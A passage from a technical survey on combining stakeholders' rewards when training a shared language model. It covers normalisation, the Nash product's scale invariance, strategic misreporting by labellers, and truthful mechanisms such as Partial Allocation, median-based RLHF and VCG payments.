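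The menu problem also arises here, because the responses to one prompt form a very small menu. A stakeholder may care a great deal about answers on medication and hardly at all about small talk, but normalising within each prompt gives her rewards the same variance on both. Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising with a mean and standard deviation estimated once from a whole dataset. This prevented the translation failures too, though they caution that training can become unstable if later data have different statistics. Using dataset-wide statistics also preserves how much each stakeholder cares about different prompts.

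Small groups of similar responses also make noise more harmful. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each estimated reward as a true value plus random error. Dividing by the standard deviation helps when the estimates are reliable, but does harm when they are noisy and close together. With a reward model fitted to comparisons, removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses. Suppose the standard deviation of a stakeholder's true rewards for a group of responses is 0.1 and that of the errors is 0.3. Errors then make up 90 percent of the variance in her estimated rewards, yet normalisation gives her estimates as much influence as accurate estimates for someone with strong preferences. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when reward models differ in reliability, and suggest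 weighting each reward by the developers' confidence in it. That would reduce the influence of a small group of stakeholders with few labels, whose wishes the developers know least about.

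## The Nash product and its protection against rescaled reports

Developers who maximise the Nash product, which is the product of the stakeholders' rewards, get the same policy whatever scale each person uses. Unlike normalisation, this doesn't require a rule for finding each stakeholder's scale. Such a rule can fail when the menu changes or when someone lies about a single response.

### Why the scale cancels

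Suppose stakeholder 1 reports c times her true rewards, for some positive c. The score of every policy π then becomes

(c × r_1(π)) × r_2(π) × ... × r_n(π) = c × (r_1(π) × r_2(π) × ... × r_n(π))

Every score changes by the same factor, so the policy that had the highest score still has it.

The training signal shows the same thing. Training changes the model's parameters in the direction of the gradient, written ∇, which is the direction that raises the objective fastest. Written as a sum of logarithms, the objective has the gradient

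∇r_1 / r_1 + ∇r_2 / r_2 + ... + ∇r_n / r_n

Multiplying r_1 by c multiplies the top and bottom of her fraction by c, so the fraction does not change. In the sharing example, the gradient is 1/x − 1/(1 − x), which does not depend on a1 or a2 and is zero at an equal split.

The training penalty can make the result depend on the scale of stakeholders' reports again. If developers subtract the penalty from the sum of logarithms, a stakeholder who exaggerates her rewards by a factor of c only adds the constant log c, which does not change the best model. If they subtract it from the geometric mean of two stakeholders' rewards, a fourfold exaggeration by one of them doubles the geometric mean, which has the same effect as halving the penalty. The model then moves further from the original, which may or may not benefit the stakeholder who exaggerated.

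The cancellation also requires c to stay fixed. Developers usually estimate r_1 from a batch of sampled responses, so the estimate fluctuates, and this noise can increase a stakeholder's weight even at p = 0. For example, if stakeholder 1's true reward is 1 but half of the batches give 0.5 and the other half 1.5, dividing by the estimate gives her an average weight of 1.33 instead of 1.

Some papers defend the Nash product with a weaker property. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Algorithms with Probing for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits*, use the product for problems such as assigning drivers to pickup zones, partly because multiplying everyone's utilities by the same constant doesn't change the best assignment. Every power mean has this property, as the first section noted.

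In the first section's example, response D has rewards of 1 and 8, and E has rewards of 3 and 4. If we multiply only the first stakeholder's rewards by 10, the higher average moves from D to E, and the higher minimum moves from E to D. The products go from 8 and 12 to 80 and 120, so E has the higher product both times. By the c^p rule, no other power mean has this stronger property.

### From bargaining to social welfare

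In his 1950 paper on bargaining, Nash considered two parties who must agree on an outcome or accept a default. He required the solution to be efficient, to treat the parties alike when their positions are symmetric, and to stay the same when either party's utility is rescaled or shifted (scale invariance). He also required that removing outcomes other than the chosen one should not change the choice. Only maximizing the product of the parties' gains over the default satisfies all four conditions.

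The proof is short if the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes:

1. Rescale and shift both utilities so that the default is worth 0 to each party and the outcome with the largest product is worth 1 to each.
2. No available outcome can have utilities that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small probability would have a product above 1.
3. Now imagine that every outcome with a sum of up to 2 were available. This larger problem is symmetric, so efficiency and symmetry require the solution to be 1 and 1.
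4. Removing the imaginary outcomes leaves 1 and 1 available, so it is also the solution to the original problem.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) credits Kaneko and Nakamura's 1979 paper with introducing the Nash product as a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for a whole society. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) reports a uniqueness result for this use too. If we can't compare one person's utilities with another's, the product of gains over a benchmark is the only welfare function that satisfies the Pareto principle and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and without a benchmark no function satisfies both.

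Elokda and colleagues therefore object to praising the Nash product as a good trade-off between fairness and efficiency, because a trade-off presupposes that utilities are comparable. They also argue that any truthful rule should ignore the scale of reported utilities, since users would otherwise inflate it. But a rule that ignores scale isn't necessarily truthful, as the lies described below show.

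The Nash product ignores the scale of each person's rewards but still reflects how strongly that person feels about one thing compared with another. Suppose half of all prompts concern medication and half are small talk. Stakeholder 1 gets 9 units of reward if the model answers all the medication prompts in her style, and 1 unit if it does so for all the small talk. Stakeholder 2, who wants a different style, gets 5 units from each. The product is largest when the model uses her style for all the medication prompts and his for all the small talk, which gives them rewards of 9 and 5. Splitting both kinds of prompt equally would give them 5 each. Multiplying all her rewards by 100 would not change which allocation has the largest product.

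### Measuring gains from a reference policy

The product still changes if we add a constant to someone's rewards. Developers can avoid this by multiplying gains instead. A stakeholder's gain is her reward under the new policy π minus her reward under a reference policy π0, such as the model before training:

g_i(π) = r_i(π) − r_i(π0)

Both terms in a stakeholder's gain must come from the same reported function. If a stakeholder reports c × r_i + k, with c positive, the constant k drops out of the difference, and c scales the whole product without changing which option maximizes it. If developers subtract a fixed number instead, k remains. Gains also suit rewards fitted to comparisons, because those rewards have no fixed zero point.

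Developers must still choose the reference, and their choice can change which response wins. With a reference worth 0 to both stakeholders, E beats D 12 to 8. With a reference worth 0 to the first stakeholder and 3 to the second, the gains are 1 and 5 for D and 3 and 1 for E, so D wins 5 to 3.

Published work measures gains from several different reference points. Elokda and colleagues suggest a benchmark in which everyone is worst off, such as a motorway without priority lanes. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests AI models on two-player games, measures each player's gain from her lowest payoff in the game. Using the lowest payoff makes the product depend on the menu again. In the previous section's example, stakeholder 1 rated A, B and C at 10, 8 and 6, and stakeholder 2 rated them at 7, 10 and 0. Measured from each person's lowest reward, A beats B by 28 to 20. If response D is added, with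 rewards of 0 and 5, B beats A by 80 to 70.

A fixed reference policy avoids this problem but carries over any bias the policy has. Suppose the original model gives stakeholder 1 a share of 0.6, gives stakeholder 2 a share of 0.2, and spends the rest on behaviour that nobody wants. If stakeholder 1's new share is x and stakeholder 2 gets the remainder, the product of their gains is (x − 0.6) × (0.8 − x), which is largest at x = 0.7. The stakeholders split the wasted 0.2 equally, so stakeholder 2 ends up with only 0.3.

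A stakeholder can also lie only about how much the reference policy is worth to her. Suppose ten people divide a model and the reference policy is worth 0 to each of them. If all report honestly, each gets a tenth. If one claims that the reference is worth 0.9 to her, the product is largest when every reported gain is 0.01, so she gets 0.91 of the model and the others get 0.01 each. She is understating her satisfaction, as discussed earlier, because she hides most of her gain. If two people make the same claim, no division gives both a positive reported gain, and training on the product fails.

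### When somebody cannot gain

If every policy leaves at least one stakeholder without a gain, the best available product is 0. As *Satiation in Fisher Markets and Approximation of Nash Social Welfare* (2017) observes for a similar case, every allocation then counts as optimal. This happens if there is even one person whom the model can't please, even if she is honest. It also happens if no change to the original model can help one stakeholder without hurting another.

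Developers can leave out people who cannot gain. *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation* (Bei, Tao and colleagues, 2023) leaves out anyone who values none of the resources. The choice is harder when several people could each gain but cannot all gain together, because developers then have to decide whom to leave out.

They could also replace any gain below some small floor, say 0.01, with the floor itself. But the floor is in the same units as the gains, so rescaling a report can again change which policy wins. Suppose policy P gives two stakeholders gains of 0 and 10, and policy Q gives them 0.05 and 1. With the floor, P wins with a product of 0.1 to Q's 0.05. If the first stakeholder multiplies her reported gains by 10, Q wins with 0.5 to P's 0.1. Adding a small constant to every gain has the same drawback.

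Even when everyone can gain, training usually starts from the reference policy, where all gains are 0 and computing the gradient would require dividing by zero. Developers therefore have to limit the weights 1/g_i, and whenever a limit applies, the stakeholder's scale affects the result.

### Lies about shape

The product does not protect against reports that change how outcomes compare with one another. In the three-response example, stakeholder 1 made A win by reporting less than 0.4 for the compromise B. If the model can mix responses, a smaller lie is enough to raise her true reward. With honest reports, the mixture with the largest product contains only B, and the true rewards are 0.7 for her and 1 for stakeholder 2. Once she reports less than 0.625 for B, the model sometimes produces A. If she reports 0.5, it produces A in a third of cases, and both true rewards are 0.8. If she reports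 0, it produces A in five sixths of cases, and the true rewards are 0.95 for her and 0.5 for stakeholder 2.

Economists studied such lies soon after the product entered welfare economics. The simplest case has two people dividing one unit of a good, where person i gets utility equal to her share raised to the power s_i. Maximising the product gives person 1 the share

x = s_1 / (s_1 + s_2)

If her utility is the square root of her share and his is linear, then s_1 is 1/2 and s_2 is 1, so she gets a third. As in Peitler and Schlag's bargaining example, the person who is easier to satisfy gets less. In bargaining theory, a curved utility function also represents aversion to risk. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler showed in 1981 that a bargainer does better when her opponent is more risk-averse, under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions.

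She can get half by claiming that her utility is linear. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) found that when two people divide a single good, each does best to report the least curved function the rules allow, whatever the other reports. If the rules exclude functions that curve upwards, both people report linear utility and divide the good equally. Without that limit, someone who reported s = 3 against a linear opponent would get three quarters.

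With several goods, people can also lie about which goods they prefer. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) studies a game in which two people choose what utility functions to report. He proves that any allocation a market with equal incomes would produce under their true utilities is an equilibrium outcome of the game (subject to a constraint in his definition of the market). The result holds for several bargaining solutions, including Nash's and Kalai-Smorodinsky's. So two people who lie may still reach a reasonable division, though the theorem doesn't exclude worse equilibria.

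### How much a lie can gain

Later work measures how much a person can gain by lying about her values. In a Fisher market, buyers with fixed budgets of artificial money buy divisible goods at prices that clear the market. With equal budgets and additive values, the market allocation maximises the Nash product. The incentive ratio is the largest factor by which one buyer can multiply her true utility by lying. Bei and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with a 2012 result that implies a ratio of 2 for the Nash product, regardless of the number of people and goods.

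The medication example is a market of this kind, with the two types of prompt as goods. Suppose stakeholder 2 reports values of 8.9 and 1.1 instead of 5 and 5, as if he too cared mainly about medication. Maximizing the product then gives him all the small talk and 44 percent of the medication prompts. His true reward rises from 5 to 7.2, a factor of 1.44, and hers falls from 9 to 5.1. The incentive ratio limits his gain but doesn't directly limit her loss.

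*Nash Social Welfare Approximation for Strategic Agents* (2016) shows that if everybody lies, the geometric mean of the true utilities in any equilibrium of a Fisher market with additive values is at least half of the best possible. These bounds depend on the setting. *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* (Polak, 2016) shows that in markets where people start with goods instead of budgets, a person can gain by an unlimited factor even if she misreports only her utility function.

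For a shared model, a weaker bound follows from a property that Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use to define proportional fairness, another name for the solution that maximises the product. If π* is that solution and π is any other policy, then

r_1(π) / r_1(π*) + ... + r_n(π) / r_n(π*) ≤ n

Otherwise, moving slightly from π* towards π would raise the sum of logarithms. If no reward is negative, no single term can exceed n. Each person who reports honestly therefore gets at least 1/n of the most she could get, so no lie can multiply her reward by more than n. The person who lied about the reference policy came close to that limit, multiplying her reward by 9.1 in a group of ten. The factor of 2 for Fisher markets doesn't apply to her lie, because in those markets getting nothing is assumed to be worth 0 to everyone.

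### Partial Allocation

Cole and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by withholding part of what each person would receive. Their Partial Allocation mechanism first finds the allocation that maximises the product of reported values. It then lets person i keep only a fraction f_i of her goods:

f_i = (product of the others' values in this allocation) / (largest product the others could have without i)

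The more her presence lowers the others' values, the less she keeps. Her final reward is f_i times her true value for her goods. This equals the product of her true value and the others' reported values, divided by a number she can't influence. If she reports honestly, the mechanism maximises this product, so she can't gain by lying.

In the medication example, stakeholder 1 would get 10 units alone and gets 9 when stakeholder 2 is present, so stakeholder 2 keeps 9/10 of his 5 units. Stakeholder 2 would get 10 units alone and gets 5 when stakeholder 1 is present, so stakeholder 1 keeps half of her 9 units. Both end up with 4.5 units. If stakeholder 2 again reports 8.9 and 1.1, he receives goods worth 7.2 units to him but keeps only 51 percent of them, which leaves him with 3.6 units.

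Cole and colleagues prove that everyone keeps at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, of what the Nash product would give them. To derive this from the inequality above, let π be the allocation that would be best for the others if person i were absent. Her term is then 0, so the other n − 1 ratios add up to at most n. Their product is therefore at most (n/(n − 1))^(n − 1), which is always below e. Since f_i is 1 divided by that product, it is above 1/e. When ten people want the same good equally, each keeps 39 percent of a tenth, and the mechanism discards 61 percent of the good. Some waste is unavoidable, because no truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of what the Nash product would give them.

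For any number c from 0 to 1, Bei and colleagues give a mechanism that limits a liar's gain to a factor of 2^(1 − c) and guarantees everyone a fraction e^(−c) of her Nash value. Raising c lowers both the possible gain from lying and the guarantee. At c = 1/2, a liar can gain at most 41 percent and everyone keeps at least 61 percent of her Nash value. They also show that Partial Allocation is not truthful in cake cutting, where people report which parts of a resource they value instead of rating fixed items. A liar can gain a factor of at least 1.44 in some cases, but never more than e. Allocating prompts may resemble cake cutting, because nobody has divided them into fixed types in advance.

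A shared model has no direct equivalent of withholding goods from one person. However, if the stakeholders are individual users, developers could answer a fraction 1 − f_i of user i's prompts with the reference model. This would multiply her expected gain by f_i, as the mechanism requires, and the proof of truthfulness seems to still hold, even for lies about the reference policy. Users would still lose much of their gain from training and could try to avoid the loss by opening other accounts.

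### Recent uses in training and matching

*GTAlign* trains a 3-billion-parameter model on the square root of U × L, where U is the user's welfare and L is the language model's own. Developers define both in advance as weighted averages. Answer quality makes up half of U and 40 percent of L, so the two parties' interests partly coincide. The paper's main reasons for using the product are that it falls to 0 if either side gets nothing and that it favours improvements for the worse-off side. On four test sets, answer quality was 4.9 percent higher and the measure of joint welfare 7.2 percent higher than with baselines, and people in a user study rated their satisfaction 11.3 percent higher.

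Before answering, the *GTAlign* model writes a table of payoffs for the user and itself and chooses the action with the highest geometric mean. Developers can alter this table without retraining the model. For customers who pay by text length, they subtract a penalty for long answers from the user's payoffs, and the model switches from asking a clarifying question to answering directly. The subtraction can change the model's choice because it alters the relative sizes of the user's payoffs, which multiplying them all by a positive constant would not do.

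*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) tests a method that applies Nash bargaining to each training step. The method searches for weights such that each objective's weight times its expected improvement from the combined update is about 1. If one objective's gradient became c times as large, dividing its weight by c would leave the update unchanged. But the algorithm keeps every weight between a minimum and a maximum for numerical stability, so the weights can fully offset rescaling only while none of them reaches a limit.

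*Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge, 2026) shows how an approximation can lose the invariance. The paper assigns objects to people according to how much they value features such as price or sound quality, and measures gains relative to a random assignment. Aldridge proves that rescaling one person's utilities doesn't change which assignment has the largest product. But for speed, the algorithm compresses each person's preferences into a single score and sorts people by it. In an earlier version, one of two people could double her reported values from (2ε, 3) to (4ε, 6), where ε is a small positive number, and change the result from an assignment with a positive product to one with a product of 0. The current version prevents this by dividing each report by its length.

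Under the current version, a person can still gain by misreporting the shape of her preferences. In Aldridge's example, person 1 values object 1 at 6.04 and object 2 at 6.38, but the sorting gives her object 1. By overstating how much she cares about the second feature, she gets object 2 and gains 0.34, while person 2 loses about 1.5 on the same scale. The problem comes from the algorithm rather than the Nash product, because the single score leaves out part of her preferences. Both people prefer object 2, so one of them always does worse than under a random assignment, and the exact product is 0 either way.

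Aldridge also simulated ten AI shopping agents competing for ten pairs of headphones. A search through 200,000 possible reports found one that raised an agent's true gain from −9.6 to 24.1. In 78 of 100 random markets, the product was 0 because no assignment gave everyone a positive gain by the compressed scores.

### Which compromises people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested whether people like the compromises that the Nash product selects. They asked adults in the United States to advise a health department on three proposals affecting three equally large groups. In one scenario, the first proposal cuts the average cost of a medical visit by 51, 1 and 1 dollars for the three groups, the second by 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third by 51 dollars for everyone. The second proposal has a higher sum than the third (203 against 153), but the third has a higher product (132,651 against 10,201).

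When the product and the sum favoured different proposals and participants saw only the numbers, 54 percent of answers matched the product and 17 percent matched the sum. With charts, 67 to 76 percent matched the product. The charts seem to have helped people understand the task, since without them only 42 percent of answers picked the proposal that both rules favoured, and guessing would give 33 percent. Participants also preferred the proposal favoured by the product when the minimum favoured a different one.

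The experiment provides little evidence about scale invariance, because all three groups' benefits were in the same units, such as dollars or days. The proposal favored by the product also depends on the zero point. If each group had already received a benefit of 100 dollars and the product included it, the second proposal would also win under the product, by about 4.08 million to 3.44 million. Participants who liked the equal proposal might well still have chosen it.

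The choice of rule matters more often in some datasets than in others. Moore and colleagues estimate that the sum and the product disagree in about 15 percent of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of everyday moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7 percent of cases in Moral Machine, a dataset of judgments about whom a self-driving car should spare.

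## Training methods that encourage truthful reports, and what they cost

Partial Allocation encourages truthful reports when training maximizes the Nash product, but it is hard to apply to a model that everyone shares. Other training methods encourage honesty by ignoring the strength of people's preferences or by charging people for their influence. All of these methods have drawbacks, and most were designed to maximize average reward rather than the reward of the worst-off.

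### What one dishonest labeller can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* studies k labellers who each compare n fixed pairs of responses. Every response has known features, such as length or politeness, and a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of these features. A dishonest labeller chooses her labels as if her weights were different. A training method is strategyproof if no labeller can raise her expected true reward by doing this, whatever the others do.

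The paper shows by example that neither Zhong and colleagues' pessimistic training for the average nor MaxMin-RLHF is strategyproof. In the MaxMin-RLHF example, labeller 1 cares about only one feature, while labeller 2 cares about that feature and a second one. Response F has some of both features, and response G has only the first.

| | F | G |
|---|---|---|
| True reward of labeller 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
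| True reward of labeller 2 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Reward labeller 1 reports if she claims to dislike the second feature | 0 | 0.75 |

With honest reports, response F has the higher minimum reward, so it wins. After the lie, F's minimum is 0 and G wins, which raises labeller 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. If the model can mix responses, it produces G only four sevenths of the time, but she still gains 0.14.

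Another example shows how much damage one person can do when developers maximise the average. Suppose ten labellers each get about 1 unit of reward from response F and nothing from G, while an eleventh gets nothing from F and 0.01 from G. Developers cap everyone's weights so that nobody can report more than 10 units. G is full of exclamation marks, which nobody cares about, but the eleventh labeller claims to love them as much as the cap allows. G then narrowly wins, and the total true reward falls from about 10 to 0.01.

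The example depends on the cap being ten times the others' true rewards. Rescaling everyone's rewards to run from 0 to 1 would stop this particular lie from working, because F would win by ten to one.

### Why truthfulness can cost so much average reward

No strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best average reward, however much data the labellers supply. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem (1973, 1975), which covers voting rules that choose one winner from people's rankings. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, one voter must be a dictator whose favourite always wins.

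To apply the theorem to training, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* turns each ranking into rewards. A labeller's favourite response is worth 1 to her, her second choice is worth slightly less than 1, and the rest are worth almost nothing. Any strategyproof training method then also works as a strategyproof voting rule, which leaves two possibilities:

- The method has a dictator. Suppose the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite, and her favourite is everyone else's last choice. The method produces her favourite, with an average reward of 1/k, although her second choice would have given an average of nearly 1.
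- The method only ever chooses between two fixed responses. If everyone finds both of them nearly worthless, the average is close to 0.

Choosing at random doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance, and the paper uses this version to conclude that a strategyproof method must be a lottery over dictators and rules that consider only two responses. Suppose ten labellers have different favourites but share a second choice that would give each of them a reward of nearly 1. A randomly drawn dictator picks her own favourite, which is worth almost nothing to the other nine, so the average reward is about 0.1.

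The bound applies to average reward in the worst case, so it doesn't guarantee any one stakeholder 1/k of what she could have had. The loss is often much smaller than the bound allows. In the three-response example, drawing a dictator at random produces A or B with equal probability. The true rewards are then 0.85 and 0.7, which average 0.775, compared with 0.85 for B.

The paper doesn't prove a bound for egalitarian objectives, but its examples also limit what can be achieved under them. A power mean with an exponent below 1 never exceeds the average, while a response that gives everyone nearly 1 scores nearly 1 at every exponent. A fixed dictator does even worse under maximin, because she can leave the others with nothing.

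### Taking the median of labellers' preferences

The impossibility proof allows people to have any preferences over the responses. Truthful rules can do better if developers can rule out some situations. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that the model can set the average level of each feature independently, anywhere between a lower and an upper limit. The possible combinations then form a box, or hyperrectangle.

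Under this assumption, developers can combine labellers' reports by taking the median. Suppose three labellers give thoroughness weights of −2, 1 and 5, so the median is 1. If the third labeller reports 100 instead of 5, the average rises from 1.3 to 33, but the median stays at 1. The first labeller could move the median only by reporting a weight above 1, which would favour the thoroughness she dislikes.

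Developers don't see these weights directly, so the proposed algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate), works as follows:

1. Estimate each labeller's weights from her comparisons.
2. Draw a region around each estimate that probably contains the weights she reported.
3. Collect all the medians that are possible when everyone's weights lie in these regions, taking the median separately for each feature.
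4. Score each policy by the least favourable of these medians, and choose the policy with the highest score.

With perfect estimates, the chosen policy sets each feature to its upper limit if the median weight is positive and to its lower limit if the median is negative. With an odd number of labellers, the median has the same sign as the majority's weights. The algorithm therefore decides each feature by majority vote, regardless of how strongly anyone feels. Labellers can't gain by lying, but a group in the minority on every feature gets nothing it wants.

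With estimates from real labels, errors can change the sign of a median, so a small incentive to lie remains. Leaving out logarithmic terms, a labeller can gain at most a constant times

κ × √(d/n)

where d is the number of features and κ (kappa) measures how poorly her comparisons cover the policies that the model might adopt. Halving the possible gain takes four times as many comparisons. Ordinary guarantees for RLHF only need data that cover the best policy. Here the data must cover every policy, because a liar might steer the model anywhere.

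If everyone is honest, the paper's bound on the loss of average reward has one term proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k × √(d/n), where k is the number of labellers and n is the number of comparisons each one supplies. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term constant, so the total number of comparisons grows eightfold.

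The √(d/k) term depends on the median approaching the average as more labellers join. The proof derives this by assuming that weights are drawn independently from a distribution without heavy tails, but the distribution also seems to need to be symmetric. Suppose 60 percent of labellers give a feature a weight of 1 and 40 percent give it −4. The average is −1, but the median is 1 however many labellers there are. If the feature can range from −1 to 1, the algorithm sets it to 1, which gives an average reward of −1, whereas setting it to −1 would give 1.

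### A truthful rule for the worst-off

A median can also serve an egalitarian objective if people's preferences differ along a single line. Economists study this case as facility location, in which a planner chooses where on a street to put something like a library. Sun and colleagues point out that people in this setting gain by exaggerating how extreme their preferences are, much as groups do in fine-tuning.

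Suppose a model's answers can have any length from 0 to 1, and each person loses one unit of reward for every unit between the actual length and her ideal. To help the worst-off person, developers choose the midpoint between the two most extreme ideals. If two people have ideals of 0 and 0.5, the midpoint is 0.25. The second person can move it to 0.5, her true ideal, by claiming that her ideal is 1.

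Choosing the median reported length removes this incentive to misreport, and so does choosing the shortest. If the extreme ideals are a distance D apart, the midpoint leaves the worst-off person D/2 from their ideal. Both truthful rules choose a length within that range, so they leave the worst-off person at most D from their ideal, which is twice the distance under the midpoint.

No truthful deterministic rule can guarantee a factor smaller than 2. If two people's ideals are 0 and 1, a rule with a smaller factor must choose a length y strictly between them. If the second person's ideal were y instead, the rule would have to choose a length strictly between 0 and y. She could then get exactly y by claiming an ideal of 1, so the rule isn't truthful.

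This loss is much smaller than 1/k suggests, and it doesn't grow with the number of people. However, this result requires everyone to lose the same amount of reward per unit of distance. If someone with an ideal of 1 loses ten units of reward per unit of distance and someone with an ideal of 0 loses one, choosing the shortest length can make the largest loss 11 times what it needs to be. Preferences over a language model's behaviour also rarely lie on a single line.

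### Charging people for their influence

Developers who charge for training can keep the average as their objective and still make truthful reporting the best strategy. Sun and colleagues consider groups, such as hospitals or departments of a company, that share the cost of fine-tuning one model. The objective is the same penalised sum of rewards as before, with each group weighted by its size.

Without payments, a group can gain by understating its reward for the response it likes least, as explained earlier. It can't do this if that reward is already 0, but Sun and colleagues prove that, for common kinds of penalty, it can usually gain by misreporting its rewards in some other way.

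Their remedy extends the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment from auction theory. Each group pays for the harm that its presence does to the others:

payment = (others' best total if the group were absent) − (others' total under the chosen model)

Both totals include the training penalty. A group's benefit after payment is its own true reward plus the others' total, minus a number it can't influence. If the group reports honestly, training maximises this sum, so the group can't do better by lying.

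In the three-response example, suppose developers maximise the sum of rewards, measured in money. With honest reports, B wins and stakeholder 1 gets a benefit of 0.7. She pays nothing, because stakeholder 2 would have got B without her. If she lies so that A wins, stakeholder 2's reward falls from 1 to 0.4, so stakeholder 1 pays the difference of 0.6 and is left with 0.4.

Sun and colleagues applied the payment to the Llama-2 7B experiments in which groups had gained by lying. With the payment, honest reporting was the best strategy in every case. A further simulation used published scores for models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The groups that valued these qualities had 4, 5 and 3 members respectively, and the table shows the results when the helpfulness group overstated its size.

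| Size reported by the first group | Value of the model to that group | Payment | Value after payment | Total value for all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (true) | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 8 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 12 | 4.00 | 6.51 | −2.51 | 4.00 |

Sun and colleagues had already proved that honesty is best under this payment, so the figures mainly illustrate its size and don't test how people would behave. The payment still works reasonably well when developers use slightly inaccurate rewards. If no reward is off by more than ε, a group of w members gains at most 2wε by lying.

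The calculation takes a lot of compute, because finding out how well the others could have done without a given group requires another training run for each group. Developers could reuse checkpoints saved during the main run, but then the guarantee of truthfulness no longer strictly holds. They could also stop the extra runs early, which preserves truthfulness but may leave them owing money to a group. Sun and colleagues prove that developers have few other options, because under the usual penalties, any two truthful payment rules for this objective differ only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

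An egalitarian may have a more basic objection to the scheme, which measures a group's stake by what it would pay. A poor hospital that needs the model badly can therefore look less concerned than a rich one with a mild preference.

### Why payments fail at low exponents

The payment works because the objective is a sum in which each group's own term is the reward it actually cares about. Sun and colleagues note that the payment therefore doesn't apply to the Nash product or to MaxMin-RLHF.

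The Nash product can be written as a sum of logarithms, but people care about their rewards rather than the logarithms. Suppose developers charge stakeholder 1 for lowering the logarithm of stakeholder 2's reward. She then wants the model that maximises r_1 + log r_2, while honest reports produce the one that maximises log r_1 + log r_2. In the sharing example with a1 = 4 and a2 = 1, honest reports give her half the model, but after the payment she would prefer three quarters, which she can get by reporting that her reward grows with the cube of her share. Partial Allocation avoids this mismatch because it multiplies her reward by a fraction instead of subtracting a payment.

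Maximin has no separate term for each person. Sun and colleagues leave open whether some other payment could work, but none can in the sharing example. If stakeholder 2's rate is 1, stakeholder 1 gets a fifth of the model when she reports a rate of 4 and half when she reports 1.

- If her true rate is 4, these shares are worth 0.8 and 2 to her. She reports honestly only if reporting 1 costs at least 1.2 more than reporting 4.
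- If her true rate is 1, they are worth 0.2 and 0.5. She reports honestly only if reporting 1 costs at most 0.3 more.

No pair of charges meets both conditions. The same conflict arises at every negative exponent, because people who report a larger scale get a smaller share. Payments can make people honest about their scale only if reporting a larger stake never reduces what they receive, but a low exponent is meant to reduce it. Sun and colleagues use normalised reports, which excludes this pair of reports, so the calculation doesn't settle the question for their setting.

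### Votes that ignore intensity

Wojtowicz and colleagues showed in August 2026 that, under some conditions, ordinary RLHF with pooled labels is close to strategyproof. They did this by relating RLHF to voting by issues. In their version, each issue is a choice between two responses that the model will face in use. Labellers vote for one of the two, and switching a vote to a response never makes that response less likely. If all labellers agree, the model follows their choice.

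Every such rule is strategyproof when rewards add up across choices. A labeller's vote on one choice doesn't affect any other, so she does best by always voting for the response she prefers. Like other rules that decide each issue separately, these rules prevent free-riding but don't compensate someone who keeps losing.

Pooled RLHF resembles such a vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features and that the model faces the same mix of choices in training and in use. Under these assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect on everyone as if it copied the label of a randomly drawn labeller for each choice. If labellers always pick the response they prefer, this is voting by issues. If each labeller's share of the labels is also the same for every choice, it is a random dictatorship.

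As an earlier section explained, a labeller always gains by exaggerating when labels are noisy. If a labeller who supplies a tenth of the labels picks her preferred response 98 percent of the time instead of 73, the pooled labels favour it 2.5 percentage points more often, and the model's average behaviour shifts accordingly. But if everyone keeps exaggerating, the labels become deterministic and the model approaches the outcome of the strategyproof vote, which is the same outcome that honest, noise-free labels would have produced.

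That model does not reflect how much people care. Suppose nine labellers prefer A to B by 0.1, and one prefers B by 1. A random dictatorship produces A nine times out of ten. Compared with a coin toss, the nine gain 0.36 in total and the one loses 0.4, so the group does worse overall. Always producing B would beat the coin toss by 0.05. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship's average reward can fall arbitrarily far short of the best possible.

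Their data suggest that such cases may be uncommon. They fitted preferences to people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses. In all four datasets, the random dictatorship lost only a limited part of the best average reward. For the language-model responses, which 2,387 annotators had compared, it still left some people worse off than a coin toss would have, as did ordinary RLHF and maximising the average.

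Wojtowicz and colleagues can prevent this by maximising the average reward subject to a minimum for everybody, which in effect gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the minimum. They don't show that this version is strategyproof, and it seems unlikely to be, because a labeller could gain the extra weight by misreporting which responses harm her so that she appears to fall below the minimum.

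### Limiting what a lie can achieve

Developers can also accept that some people will lie and restrict how far a lie can take them. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, do this for groups defined by their favourite response. (NLHF, or Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that no other policy beats in comparisons.) They propose two requirements. If a share w of the population likes a response best, the model should produce it with a probability of at least α × w, where α (alpha) is a number up to 1 that may depend on the population's preferences. And if that group lies, the probability should never exceed

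γ_1 × w + γ_2, where γ_1 + γ_2 = 1

When both γ values are 1/2, a tenth of the population cannot raise the probability of its favourite response above 55 percent. When γ_1 = 1, the limit is 10 percent. Unregularised RLHF has no such limit, since with two responses, a group slightly larger than half the population can get its favourite every time.

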